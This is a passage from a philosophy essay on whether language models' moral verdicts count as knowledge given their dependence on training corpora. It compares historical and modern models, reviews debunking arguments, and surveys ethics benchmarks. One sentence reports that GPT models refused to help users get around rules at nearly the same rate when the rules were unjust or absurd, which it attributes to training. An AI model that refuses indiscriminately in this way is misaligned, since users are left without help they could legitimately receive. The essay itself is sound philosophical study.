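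A chatbot might be in the princess's position if its developer had removed every moral error from its corpus. Its verdicts could be safe, but the people who filtered the text would deserve most of the credit. The model is impressively good at predicting what authors write, but it would have been equally good at this with a corpus full of errors.

Experiments could help to settle how much credit a model deserves when its moral verdict is correct. Suppose a model condemned spanking even after training on authors who mostly approved of it, because it had applied their own principles about cruelty more consistently than they did. If the verdict was correct, that would be partly due to how the model handled the text. If the model's verdict simply followed the majority view in each corpus it was trained on, there would be little reason to credit the model.

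Klenk's step from lack of knowledge to doubt is less convincing. If the princess learned the whole story about the mathematicians, she would have an excellent reason to keep trusting her book, although her belief would have a new basis. Similarly, someone with a lottery ticket may accept that she does not know it will lose and still be almost certain that it will. A user could therefore accept that a chatbot's verdict is not knowledge and still consider it good evidence.

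### Symmetry between corpora

Bogardus rejects the evolutionary arguments from sensitivity and safety, but he takes one worry seriously. Suppose your thermometer reads 70 degrees Fahrenheit and mine reads 80. If you have no independent reason to prefer yours, it would be arbitrary to stick with it just because it is yours. Bogardus thinks the same is true if my thermometer never appears, but you learn that yours could easily have read 80 in the same room. The argument about morality has this shape:

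1. Evolution could easily have given people different moral feelings, and so different moral beliefs.
2. It is unclear whether we are in a better position to judge than those people would have been.
3. So it would be arbitrary to insist that our moral beliefs are knowledge.

Bogardus exempts anyone who can grasp moral truths directly or learns them by divine revelation. He thinks the argument threatens people whose moral judgments all depend on feelings or other mental intermediaries. A language model seems to be in at least as weak a position, since it depends on what people wrote. Researchers can also train its counterparts, so they need not be imaginary.

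A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether the two sides are equally reliable. Let $r_A$ be the probability that model A is right about a question of this kind, and $r_B$ the probability for model B. Assume that their errors are independent and that both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If the models disagree, the odds that A is right are

$$\frac{r_A(1-r_B)}{(1-r_A)\,r_B}$$

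Suppose $r_A$ is 0.9. If $r_B$ is also 0.9, the odds that A is right are even, and a user who trusted A should now be undecided. If $r_B$ is 0.7, the odds are about 3.9 to 1, so the probability that A is right falls only from 90% to about 79%. If $r_B$ is 0.5, model B is no more reliable than a coin toss, and the probability that A is right stays at 90%.

Learning that another corpus would have produced the opposite verdict is therefore not enough reason to doubt the model's verdict. The user also needs some idea of how the corpora compare. Bogardus makes a related point with the example of a friend of Copernicus who learns from him privately that the Earth goes round the Sun. If the friend had lived elsewhere and trusted the experts there, he would have believed the opposite. He still knows the truth, because Copernicus had better evidence than those experts.

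A modern corpus has this sort of advantage over talkie's on at least part of the question about spanking. talkie defended spanking with a claim about how punishment affects children's behaviour. Researchers have since studied those effects, and talkie could not have learned from their work. A user can therefore prefer the modern chatbot on this point without first assuming that spanking is wrong.

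Other considerations give a less clear reason to trust one model over the other. Suppose spanking did improve behaviour, and the models disagreed about whether parents may hit a child for that purpose. Preferring the modern corpus because its authors had more respect for children would come close to assuming the answer. It would be even harder to choose between two chatbots trained on different selections of the modern web, since both would have access to the same research.

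### A missing explanation

On a rival view, the problem is how the belief came about, not whether it could easily have been false. Korman and Locke (2020) argue in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* that a belief is directly undermined when we discover that it neither explains nor is explained by the facts it concerns. If you realise that your beliefs about who has a crush on you came from a toy fortune-teller, you should drop them, because people's feelings had no influence on its answers.

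Their main example is meant to show that this holds even for a safe belief. Some Martians tell Jack that protons cause a certain kind of streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and he believes them. He then learns that they had done no physics and only liked the sound of the word "proton". A law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else. Protons do cause such streaks by laws of nature, so Jack's belief could not easily have been false, but he should still abandon it.

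Someone who sees a fire in the fireplace can reasonably believe that smoke is coming out of the chimney, although that smoke did not cause her belief. An explanatory requirement must allow for such cases, so Korman and Locke suggest that some facts about the same subject, such as smoke she has seen before, must help to explain her belief. They admit that they have not yet said exactly what counts as the same subject.

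Clarke-Doane and Baras think the demand for an explanation gets its appeal from ordinary cases. If nothing about a glass of water explains your belief that it is there, you are probably hallucinating, and hallucination is an unreliable way to find water. On their view, the unreliability is the reason for doubt. They could also say that Jack's method was to believe whatever Martians like the sound of, which could easily have misled him about other particles. This reply has some force, but it again depends on describing the method in the way that gives the desired result.

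Realists sometimes answer with a third-factor explanation, in which one fact explains both why we believe an act is good and why it is good. For feeding children, that fact might be that it helps them survive. Korman and Locke object that this answer relies on the moral belief that survival is good, which the lack of an explanation connecting our moral beliefs to moral facts has already undermined.

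If moral facts explain nothing and Korman and Locke are right, corpus experiments add nothing to the case for doubt, because even a verdict common to all corpora would be undermined.

Baras reaches a similar conclusion about science in general. He considers realists who think that moral facts are not natural facts and cause nothing, and asks whether empirical research could show that their moral beliefs are insensitive to the truth. The answer depends on what sensitivity means:

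- If it requires a causal connection, these realists have already denied that there is one.
- If it requires some other explanatory connection, that is not something scientists could discover.
- If it has Nozick's meaning, the answer depends on how to treat impossible suppositions and on whether we may assume that our moral beliefs are true, which are questions for philosophers.

Knowing more about what caused the beliefs would not help on any of these readings. Baras makes a good case, but for a limited claim. He asks whether this kind of realism leaves all moral beliefs unjustified, and he sets aside doubts about particular ones. His argument also concerns sensitivity, whereas whether a developer could easily have ended up with the opposite verdict on spanking is a question about safety. Answering that question requires empirical evidence.

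Experiments could also help to assess the explanatory diagnosis if moral facts are natural facts. Suppose the wrongness of spanking consists partly in the fear and pain it causes. A researcher could retrain the model without first-hand accounts by people whose parents hit them, and compare it with a model retrained without the same amount of general opinion about discipline. If the verdict changed only when the first-hand accounts were missing, this would suggest that children's suffering helps to explain the verdict. If it changed only when the general opinion was missing, the result would be harder to interpret, because some of those opinions may have been responses to suffering that the writers had seen.

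### The user who does not know how the model was trained

Nadia has a four-year-old. She asks the chatbot whether spanking is wrong, accepts its answer, and knows nothing about how it was trained.

Nadia may be justified in believing the chatbot's answer even if the chatbot is unreliable. Baras thinks someone who reads 12:06 from a broken clock is justified in believing that time as long as she does not know, and could not have known, that the clock is broken. Korman and Locke add that people may be entitled to accept testimony without first checking that its source is reliable. Nadia's case is less clear. A chatbot's answer may not count as testimony, since it is uncertain whether anyone is vouching for it. She could also have found out quite easily that chatbots learn from text and sometimes contradict each other.

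Justification alone would not give Nadia knowledge. If the chatbot could easily have given the opposite verdict, she could easily have acquired the opposite belief. Klenk allows that people can gain knowledge from others, but only if their own ability to judge when and whom to trust contributes to their reaching a true belief. Nadia could perhaps claim some credit if she had learned which kinds of moral question the chatbot handles badly, but it is hard to see how she could have learned this without another way to check its verdicts.

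How she should respond to learning more depends on what she learns. The table compares two possible discoveries. In the first, every corpus the developer might easily have used leads to the same verdict, but moral facts do not explain that verdict. In the second, comparable corpora lead to opposite verdicts.

| View | Same verdict, but moral facts do not explain it | Opposite verdicts |
|---|---|---|
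| Only disagreement or unreliability matters | No reason for doubt | Reason for doubt |
| Modal security | No reason for doubt | Can be a reason for doubt |
| Knowledge as an achievement | Reason for doubt if the model's ability deserves little credit | The same |
| Symmetry | No reason for doubt | Reason for doubt unless she can tell which corpus is better |
| Missing explanation | Reason for doubt | Reason for doubt only if it suggests that moral facts do not explain the verdict |

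Nadia therefore doesn't need to settle the whole dispute before responding when comparable chatbots conflict. Most of these views would allow her to be less confident, though for different reasons. The views differ much more about a verdict that all the corpora share.

If Nadia's parents spanked her and she grew up thinking it normal, she might have thought otherwise in another family, so she has the same kind of reason to doubt her opinion as she has to doubt the chatbot's. It would be inconsistent for her to reject the chatbot's verdict because of its corpus and then rely on her upbringing without asking the same questions about it.

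She could instead ask for the chatbot's reasons. If it cites a study of how spanking affects children, she can look the study up, and if it gives an argument, she can judge whether the steps follow. Her belief would then rest partly on what she had checked, so the chatbot's reliability would matter less. The corpus could still influence her by affecting which arguments the chatbot gives, so she has good reason to ask for the best case on the other side too.

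## Comparison with factual knowledge, and replies from other views of morality

Nadia could also ask the chatbot whether the continents move, and the answer would be yes, by a few centimetres a year. The answer from a model trained only on text from before 1931 would very probably be no, because most geologists writing in English still rejected continental drift, which Alfred Wegener had proposed in 1912. Nobody thinks this difference discredits the modern chatbot's geology.

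Historical models do badly at science in general. Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice questions from school science tests. On the easier set, where guessing would score about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 43.3%, talkie 55.8% and the modern Qwen3-4B 77.4%. Outdated science in the training text explains only part of this gap, since GPT-2 XL, an early and much smaller model trained on modern text, scored 50.8%, lower than talkie. The wording of a test also affects scores. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a separate test of common sense in nineteenth-century prose, TypewriterLM's score rose by about 4 percentage points and Qwen's fell by 12.

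### Why corpus-dependence proves too much

If a verdict's dependence on the training corpus were enough to show that it was not knowledge, the chatbot would not know that the continents move, and nobody could learn this from it. This parity reply succeeds against any argument that relies only on historical text. If training on a corpus from 1930 is too remote a possibility to undermine the chatbot's geological verdicts, it is also too remote to undermine its moral verdicts, because the corpus is the same.

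Although modern corpora are consistent about the continents and not about spanking, they are also inconsistent on some factual questions. Two models trained on different selections of recent web pages might well give different answers about whether a daily glass of wine is bad for the heart, and that would be a reason for caution too.

To single out morality, a sceptic therefore needs the further premise that people can find out which corpus is right about geology or wine by some method that is not available in ethics.

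### What might set morality apart

The obvious candidate is experiment. In the 1960s, measurements of magnetism in the ocean floor persuaded most geologists that Wegener had been broadly right about continental drift, and satellites now track the continents' movement directly. The readings would have been the same whatever geologists had written. The chatbot has measured nothing, but it learned from authors whose views the measurements had corrected. No instrument measures the wrongness of spanking, although researchers can measure its effects.

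Mathematics shows that this premise is too simple. A model can pass on mathematical knowledge, even though mathematicians settle theorems by proof rather than experiment. People on both sides of a mathematical dispute accept a proof as settling it. A better premise would be that ethics has no such accepted procedure for disputes that remain once people agree on the facts.

McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, traces the difference between factual and moral knowledge back to evolution. He defends the evolutionary argument against moral realism and considers the objection that it would also undermine physics and mathematics. He answers that science and mathematics had better starting points. Primates who were bad at arithmetic or at spotting causes died sooner, so natural selection favoured roughly true beliefs about numbers and causes, and scientists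 later built on them. He thinks selection gave no such advantage to true moral beliefs.

Something similar could apply to text. Builders whose books were wrong about the strength of stone would have seen their bridges collapse, whereas societies that defended slavery in print lasted for centuries. A realist who identifies moral facts with natural facts could reply that the misery and revolts of enslaved people were also feedback about an error. If so, that feedback was slow and much easier for authors to ignore than a collapsed bridge.

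Another possible difference is that ethics has no agreed measure of improvement. Geologists can point to observations that continental drift explains and the theory of fixed continents does not. McKay asks how we could know that our understanding of moral truth had improved if our only access to it were the intuitions we started with.

The same lack may explain why deferring to experts is normal in many fields but seems suspicious in morality. Sarah McGrath argued in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) that this contrast is a problem for realists who think morality resembles those fields. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself. Some philosophers claim that their training makes their moral intuitions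 more reliable, much as training in physics improves judgments about physics, an analogy Rini discusses in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*. But physicists in training regularly learn from experiments that their judgments were wrong, and it is hard to say what would correct moral philosophers in the same way.

Developers have the same difficulty when they test models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate models' ethics and found that 52 scored verdicts against a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd workers or experts. A model does better on such a test by agreeing with the people who supplied the answers, so talkie might well have beaten GPT-5.5 on a test written by people in 1930.

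Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, considers a check that needs no new measurements. The truths in a subject are systematic if they are consistent and support one another. If so, a model could use the true statements in its corpus to fill gaps and correct errors. For example, geological writing from 1930 contained a clue to its own mistake, because it described fossils of the same land animals on both sides of the Atlantic.

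Queloz argues that truths about values may be much less systematic. Honesty might require telling a dying man that his son has been arrested, while kindness requires keeping quiet. Both requirements can be real, so a model can't treat the conflict as evidence that either is mistaken. Someone still has to decide which value comes first, and Queloz stresses that such decisions are personal. Muriel Leuenberger has used this point to argue against AI moral advisers tailored to individual users, and Queloz responds to her in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*.

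Some evidence suggests that models represent such conflicts without resolving them. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) identified directions in models' internal activity that correspond to six moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, and others that correspond to dilemmas. The direction for a dilemma was only partly a combination of the directions for the concerns involved. The study concludes that the model represents the tension between them rather than a settled judgment. It also found that the relations between the six concerns seemed to follow the statistics of the corpus rather than the grouping predicted by moral foundations theory. But there were only ten possible groupings, so even a perfect match with the predicted one could have arisen by chance one time in ten.

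Queloz's argument is convincing for conflicts like the one between honesty and kindness. It is less convincing when a corpus contains a general principle and an exception to it that nobody defends. talkie's selective support for equality looks much more like a mistake than a clash of values. Moral text is probably systematic enough for a model to find some errors in it, though fewer than in text about geology.

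### Whether later text is better

A defender of the modern chatbot can also reply that its corpus is better. Most published authors before 1931 who wrote about empire or the duties of wives were neither colonial subjects nor wives. A modern corpus includes far more writing by people who lived under these arrangements. It also includes many of the old books and generations of objections to them, whereas talkie's corpus could not include objections published after 1930.

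A critic will say that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. Counting a servant's complaint as evidence about how masters should behave already involves a moral view, one that is more common in modern text. The spread of a view also doesn't make it true. McKay, drawing on work by Matthew Braddock, points out that cultures pass on whatever beliefs gain adherents. People who think contraception is immoral tend to have more children, and people who think they must impose their way of life on others may wipe out their rivals. He suggests that even the belief that everyone should have equal access to education plausibly spread because it brought economic advantages. *Moral Skepticism* (2014) lists, among the ordinary grounds for scepticism, that people's moral views often seem to reflect private interest or cultural practice more than recognition of independent facts.

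The critic is right that later text isn't more reliable just because it is later, but it has some advantages that don't depend on any disputed moral verdict. Many defenders of slavery relied on false claims about the abilities of enslaved people. Those who also had a financial interest in slavery would have agreed that a judge should not have a financial interest in the case before him, so by their own standards their writing about slavery was poor evidence. This gives us a reason to prefer the modern corpus on slavery without first assuming that slavery is wrong.

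It helps much less with euthanasia, on which people still disagree even when they have the same facts and have heard the same testimony. Even when a model's corpus includes an objection, the model may not give it the weight it deserves. An excellent argument may have little effect on the model's verdict if few authors repeat it.

### Whether a model can reason its way out

Perhaps a model could correct its corpus by reasoning about it. William FitzPatrick makes a similar claim about people, that careful reflection lets us see why some acts are wrong and so escape the influence of evolution on our moral beliefs. McKay replies that we can't reflect on whether an act is wrong without some prior idea of what makes acts wrong, and that evolution shaped this idea. He compares us to a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him bad data, and who can't make it accurate by thinking hard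 about it.

A model's training text supplies its starting points, and a small calculation shows how much they matter. Suppose a model considers three claims that can't all be true, because nobody should be denied a basic right:

- A: Basic rights do not depend on sex.
- B: Voting is a basic right.
- C: Women should not be allowed to vote.

Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities that training has led the model to give these claims. If it treats them as independent and then rules out the case in which all three are true, its new probability for C is

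$$c' = \frac{c - abc}{1 - abc}$$

and the other two change in the same way. The table shows the result for two invented corpora.

| Claim | First corpus, before | First corpus, after | Second corpus, before | Second corpus, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 82% | 70% | 36% |
| B | 80% | 65% | 80% | 57% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 95% | 89% |

With the first corpus, reflection leads the model to reverse its verdict on votes for women. With the second, the same reasoning leads it to keep that verdict and give up its belief in equal rights instead. Reflection can correct an error if the model holds the error less firmly than the truths that conflict with it, but the model has no internal way to check whether this is so.

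McKay allows that people may be able to revise their first intuitions once their understanding matures. He thinks this gives them some distance from their starting points but doesn't make them independent of them. This distance is not enough for someone who doubts all of morality, but a developer who thinks her corpus is right about most things and wrong about a few has more reason to be satisfied with it.

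Some realists hope to start from truths that need no prior moral judgment. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau hold that "cruelty is wrong" is true because of the concepts involved, so anyone who fully understands them could come to know it. McKay answers that "a pegasus has wings" is true in the same way but does not show that any pegasus exists. For a model, the difficulty is mostly in applying such truths to particular cases. The writers in talkie's corpus presumably agreed that cruelty is wrong, but talkie still called spanking justifiable.

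Researchers disagree about how well actual models reason about ethics. MoReBench, a 2025 test, has 1,000 dilemmas with rubrics, or lists of points that a good answer should cover, written by philosophers. The best models' answers covered only about 60% to 75% of these points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers and the models did different tasks, so they had models write rubrics too. In 100 cases, the rubrics from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. In a further comparison with 11 models, they counted 5,748 points that only a model's rubric included and 2,542 that only the philosophers' rubrics included. They conclude that models are considerably better at moral reasoning than earlier researchers believed.

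Their results for small models suggest a more cautious conclusion. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored 54.1% compared with Gemini's 71.9%. Apparently, any model trained to predict enough writing about ethics easily learns to list the relevant considerations. To correct its training text, a model would also have to detect where the writers had given those considerations the wrong weight.

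A model would also need to make its verdicts fit together. Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that models are worse at this than at judging single cases. He and two colleagues wrote 100 series of seven statements, each describing something more worth choosing than the one before, and had models choose between these and 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose the later statements in a series more often than the earlier ones. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, while GLM 4.5 scored 10% before post-training. Much of the coherence that reflection requires may therefore come from post-training and depend on the developer's choices.

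Post-training can also keep a model from acting on moral distinctions it is able to make. In another of Lazar's studies, OpenAI's GPT models refused to help users get around rules at a high rate, and the rate was almost the same when the rule was unjust or absurd. Lazar and his colleagues attribute this to training rather than a lack of ability.

Good arguments are not necessarily a sign of good reflection, either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* sorted more than 600 answers from 13 models into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. About 86% of the answers appealed to the abstract principles typical of the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% among people. The models' choices mostly fitted their reasons. Mismatches were largest in some mid-sized models and smallest in the largest models trained for reasoning, so they may be shrinking. But the verdicts of Liu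 and colleagues' models still depended on the balance of opinion in their training data, even when the models wrote out their reasoning.

### If all moral justification comes from testimony

Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, explores the view that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from what others have said. On this view, being told that an act is wrong gives a person some justification for believing it. People would then depend on testimony just as models do, and it would not be unusual to have learned one's morals from a corpus.

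Jones's most original argument is that if people could discover moral truths by intuition alone, we should expect a few moral prodigies. Some children do advanced mathematics, but no child has written a great work of moral philosophy, and adults don't go to children for moral advice. The argument is suggestive, but history and law also have few child prodigies, and lack of experience seems enough to explain that.

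An obvious objection is that the first person to call something wrong could not have learned it from anyone else. Jones replies with Jennifer Lackey's example of a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately, so her pupils come to know that it is true. People can therefore learn from a speaker who doesn't know or even believe what she says, as long as she is reliable. If this is right, a chatbot's lack of beliefs would not prevent Nadia from learning from it.

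It would still have to be reliable, and corpus-dependence raises doubts about its reliability. Jones treats the justification of moral beliefs and their reliability as separate problems, and leaves reliability to theories others have developed. Someone who innocently trusted talkie would be as justified as Nadia.

The view also makes conflicts harder to resolve. If two chatbots disagree and testimony is the only basic source of moral justification, Nadia can only look for more testimony, much of which may come from the same writers. Jones discusses a related problem, justification laundering, in which someone asserts a claim without justification, hears it back from another person and so becomes justified in believing it. Chatbots could make this common, since a person's unsupported opinion can enter the training text and come back to her as advice. Jones points out that rival theories have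 similar problems, and claims only that the view deserves serious attention.

### If there is no single moral truth

The calculation that talkie and GPT-5.5 made at least ten errors between them depends on the assumption that each question has one true answer. Several views of morality reject or reinterpret this assumption.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a set of standards, such as those of a culture. Some relativists use the speaker's standards. On their view, talkie and GPT-5.5 don't contradict each other, just as two people in different cities don't when one says "it's raining here" and the other says "it isn't raining here", so the minimum number of errors falls from ten to zero. Other relativists use the standards of the person whose act is being judged. On their view, the models do contradict each other when they give opposite verdicts on the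 same act. If a couple married in Virginia in 1925, the standards of that time and place either permitted the marriage or did not, so only one of the verdicts can be right.

Relativism also introduces a new kind of error. If a Jordanian user asks whether divorce is wrong, the chatbot's answer may be true by the standards most common in its corpus but false by the standards of her society. She could easily be misled if she doesn't know which standards the answer reflects. Relativists who use a society's prevailing standards also face a problem, because they have to say that someone who condemned bans on interracial marriage while nearly everyone around her supported them was mistaken at the time.

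Constructivists think that moral truths are whatever would result from a certain kind of reasoning or agreement. In versions that follow Immanuel Kant, the result is the same for everyone, so if two models really contradict each other, one of them is still wrong. Street, whose evolutionary argument opposed realism, holds instead that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from her own values, given the facts. Two people with very different values could then reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

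On either version, what people value or would agree to helps determine what is right, and it also affects what they write. A corpus is therefore a more natural source of moral knowledge on these views than it is for realists who think moral facts cause nothing. But most writing does not come from careful reasoning or fair agreement, so a model that follows the majority of its corpus could still be wrong.

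Lazar's tests suit this approach because they draw on the political philosopher John Rawls and don't assume that dilemmas have objectively right answers. They assess whether a verdict is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range. But that range changes over time, so talkie's verdict on interracial marriage might have fallen within it in 1930.

Expressivists hold that moral statements primarily express attitudes rather than describe facts. To say that spanking is wrong is, roughly, to express disapproval of it. Two people who disagree about spanking are then more like people who want to go to different restaurants, and neither has necessarily made a factual mistake. This view is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may have no attitudes to express. If it has none, its verdict is more like a sample of other people's attitudes, altered by the developer. Nadia could still adopt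 the attitude, as people often adopt their friends' attitudes, but she wouldn't have learned a fact in the ordinary sense.

Simon Blackburn and some other expressivists want to keep the ordinary idea that a moral view can be mistaken. Roughly, Blackburn thinks that someone who worries that her own view is mistaken is worrying that she would give it up if she became better informed or more sympathetic. Nadia can then call talkie's verdict on spanking false, and in doing so she rejects the attitude behind it. She can also ask whether she would keep the attitude she took from her own chatbot if she improved in these ways. If a slightly different selection of recent web pages would have reversed the chatbot's verdict, she has some reason to suspect that she would not keep it.
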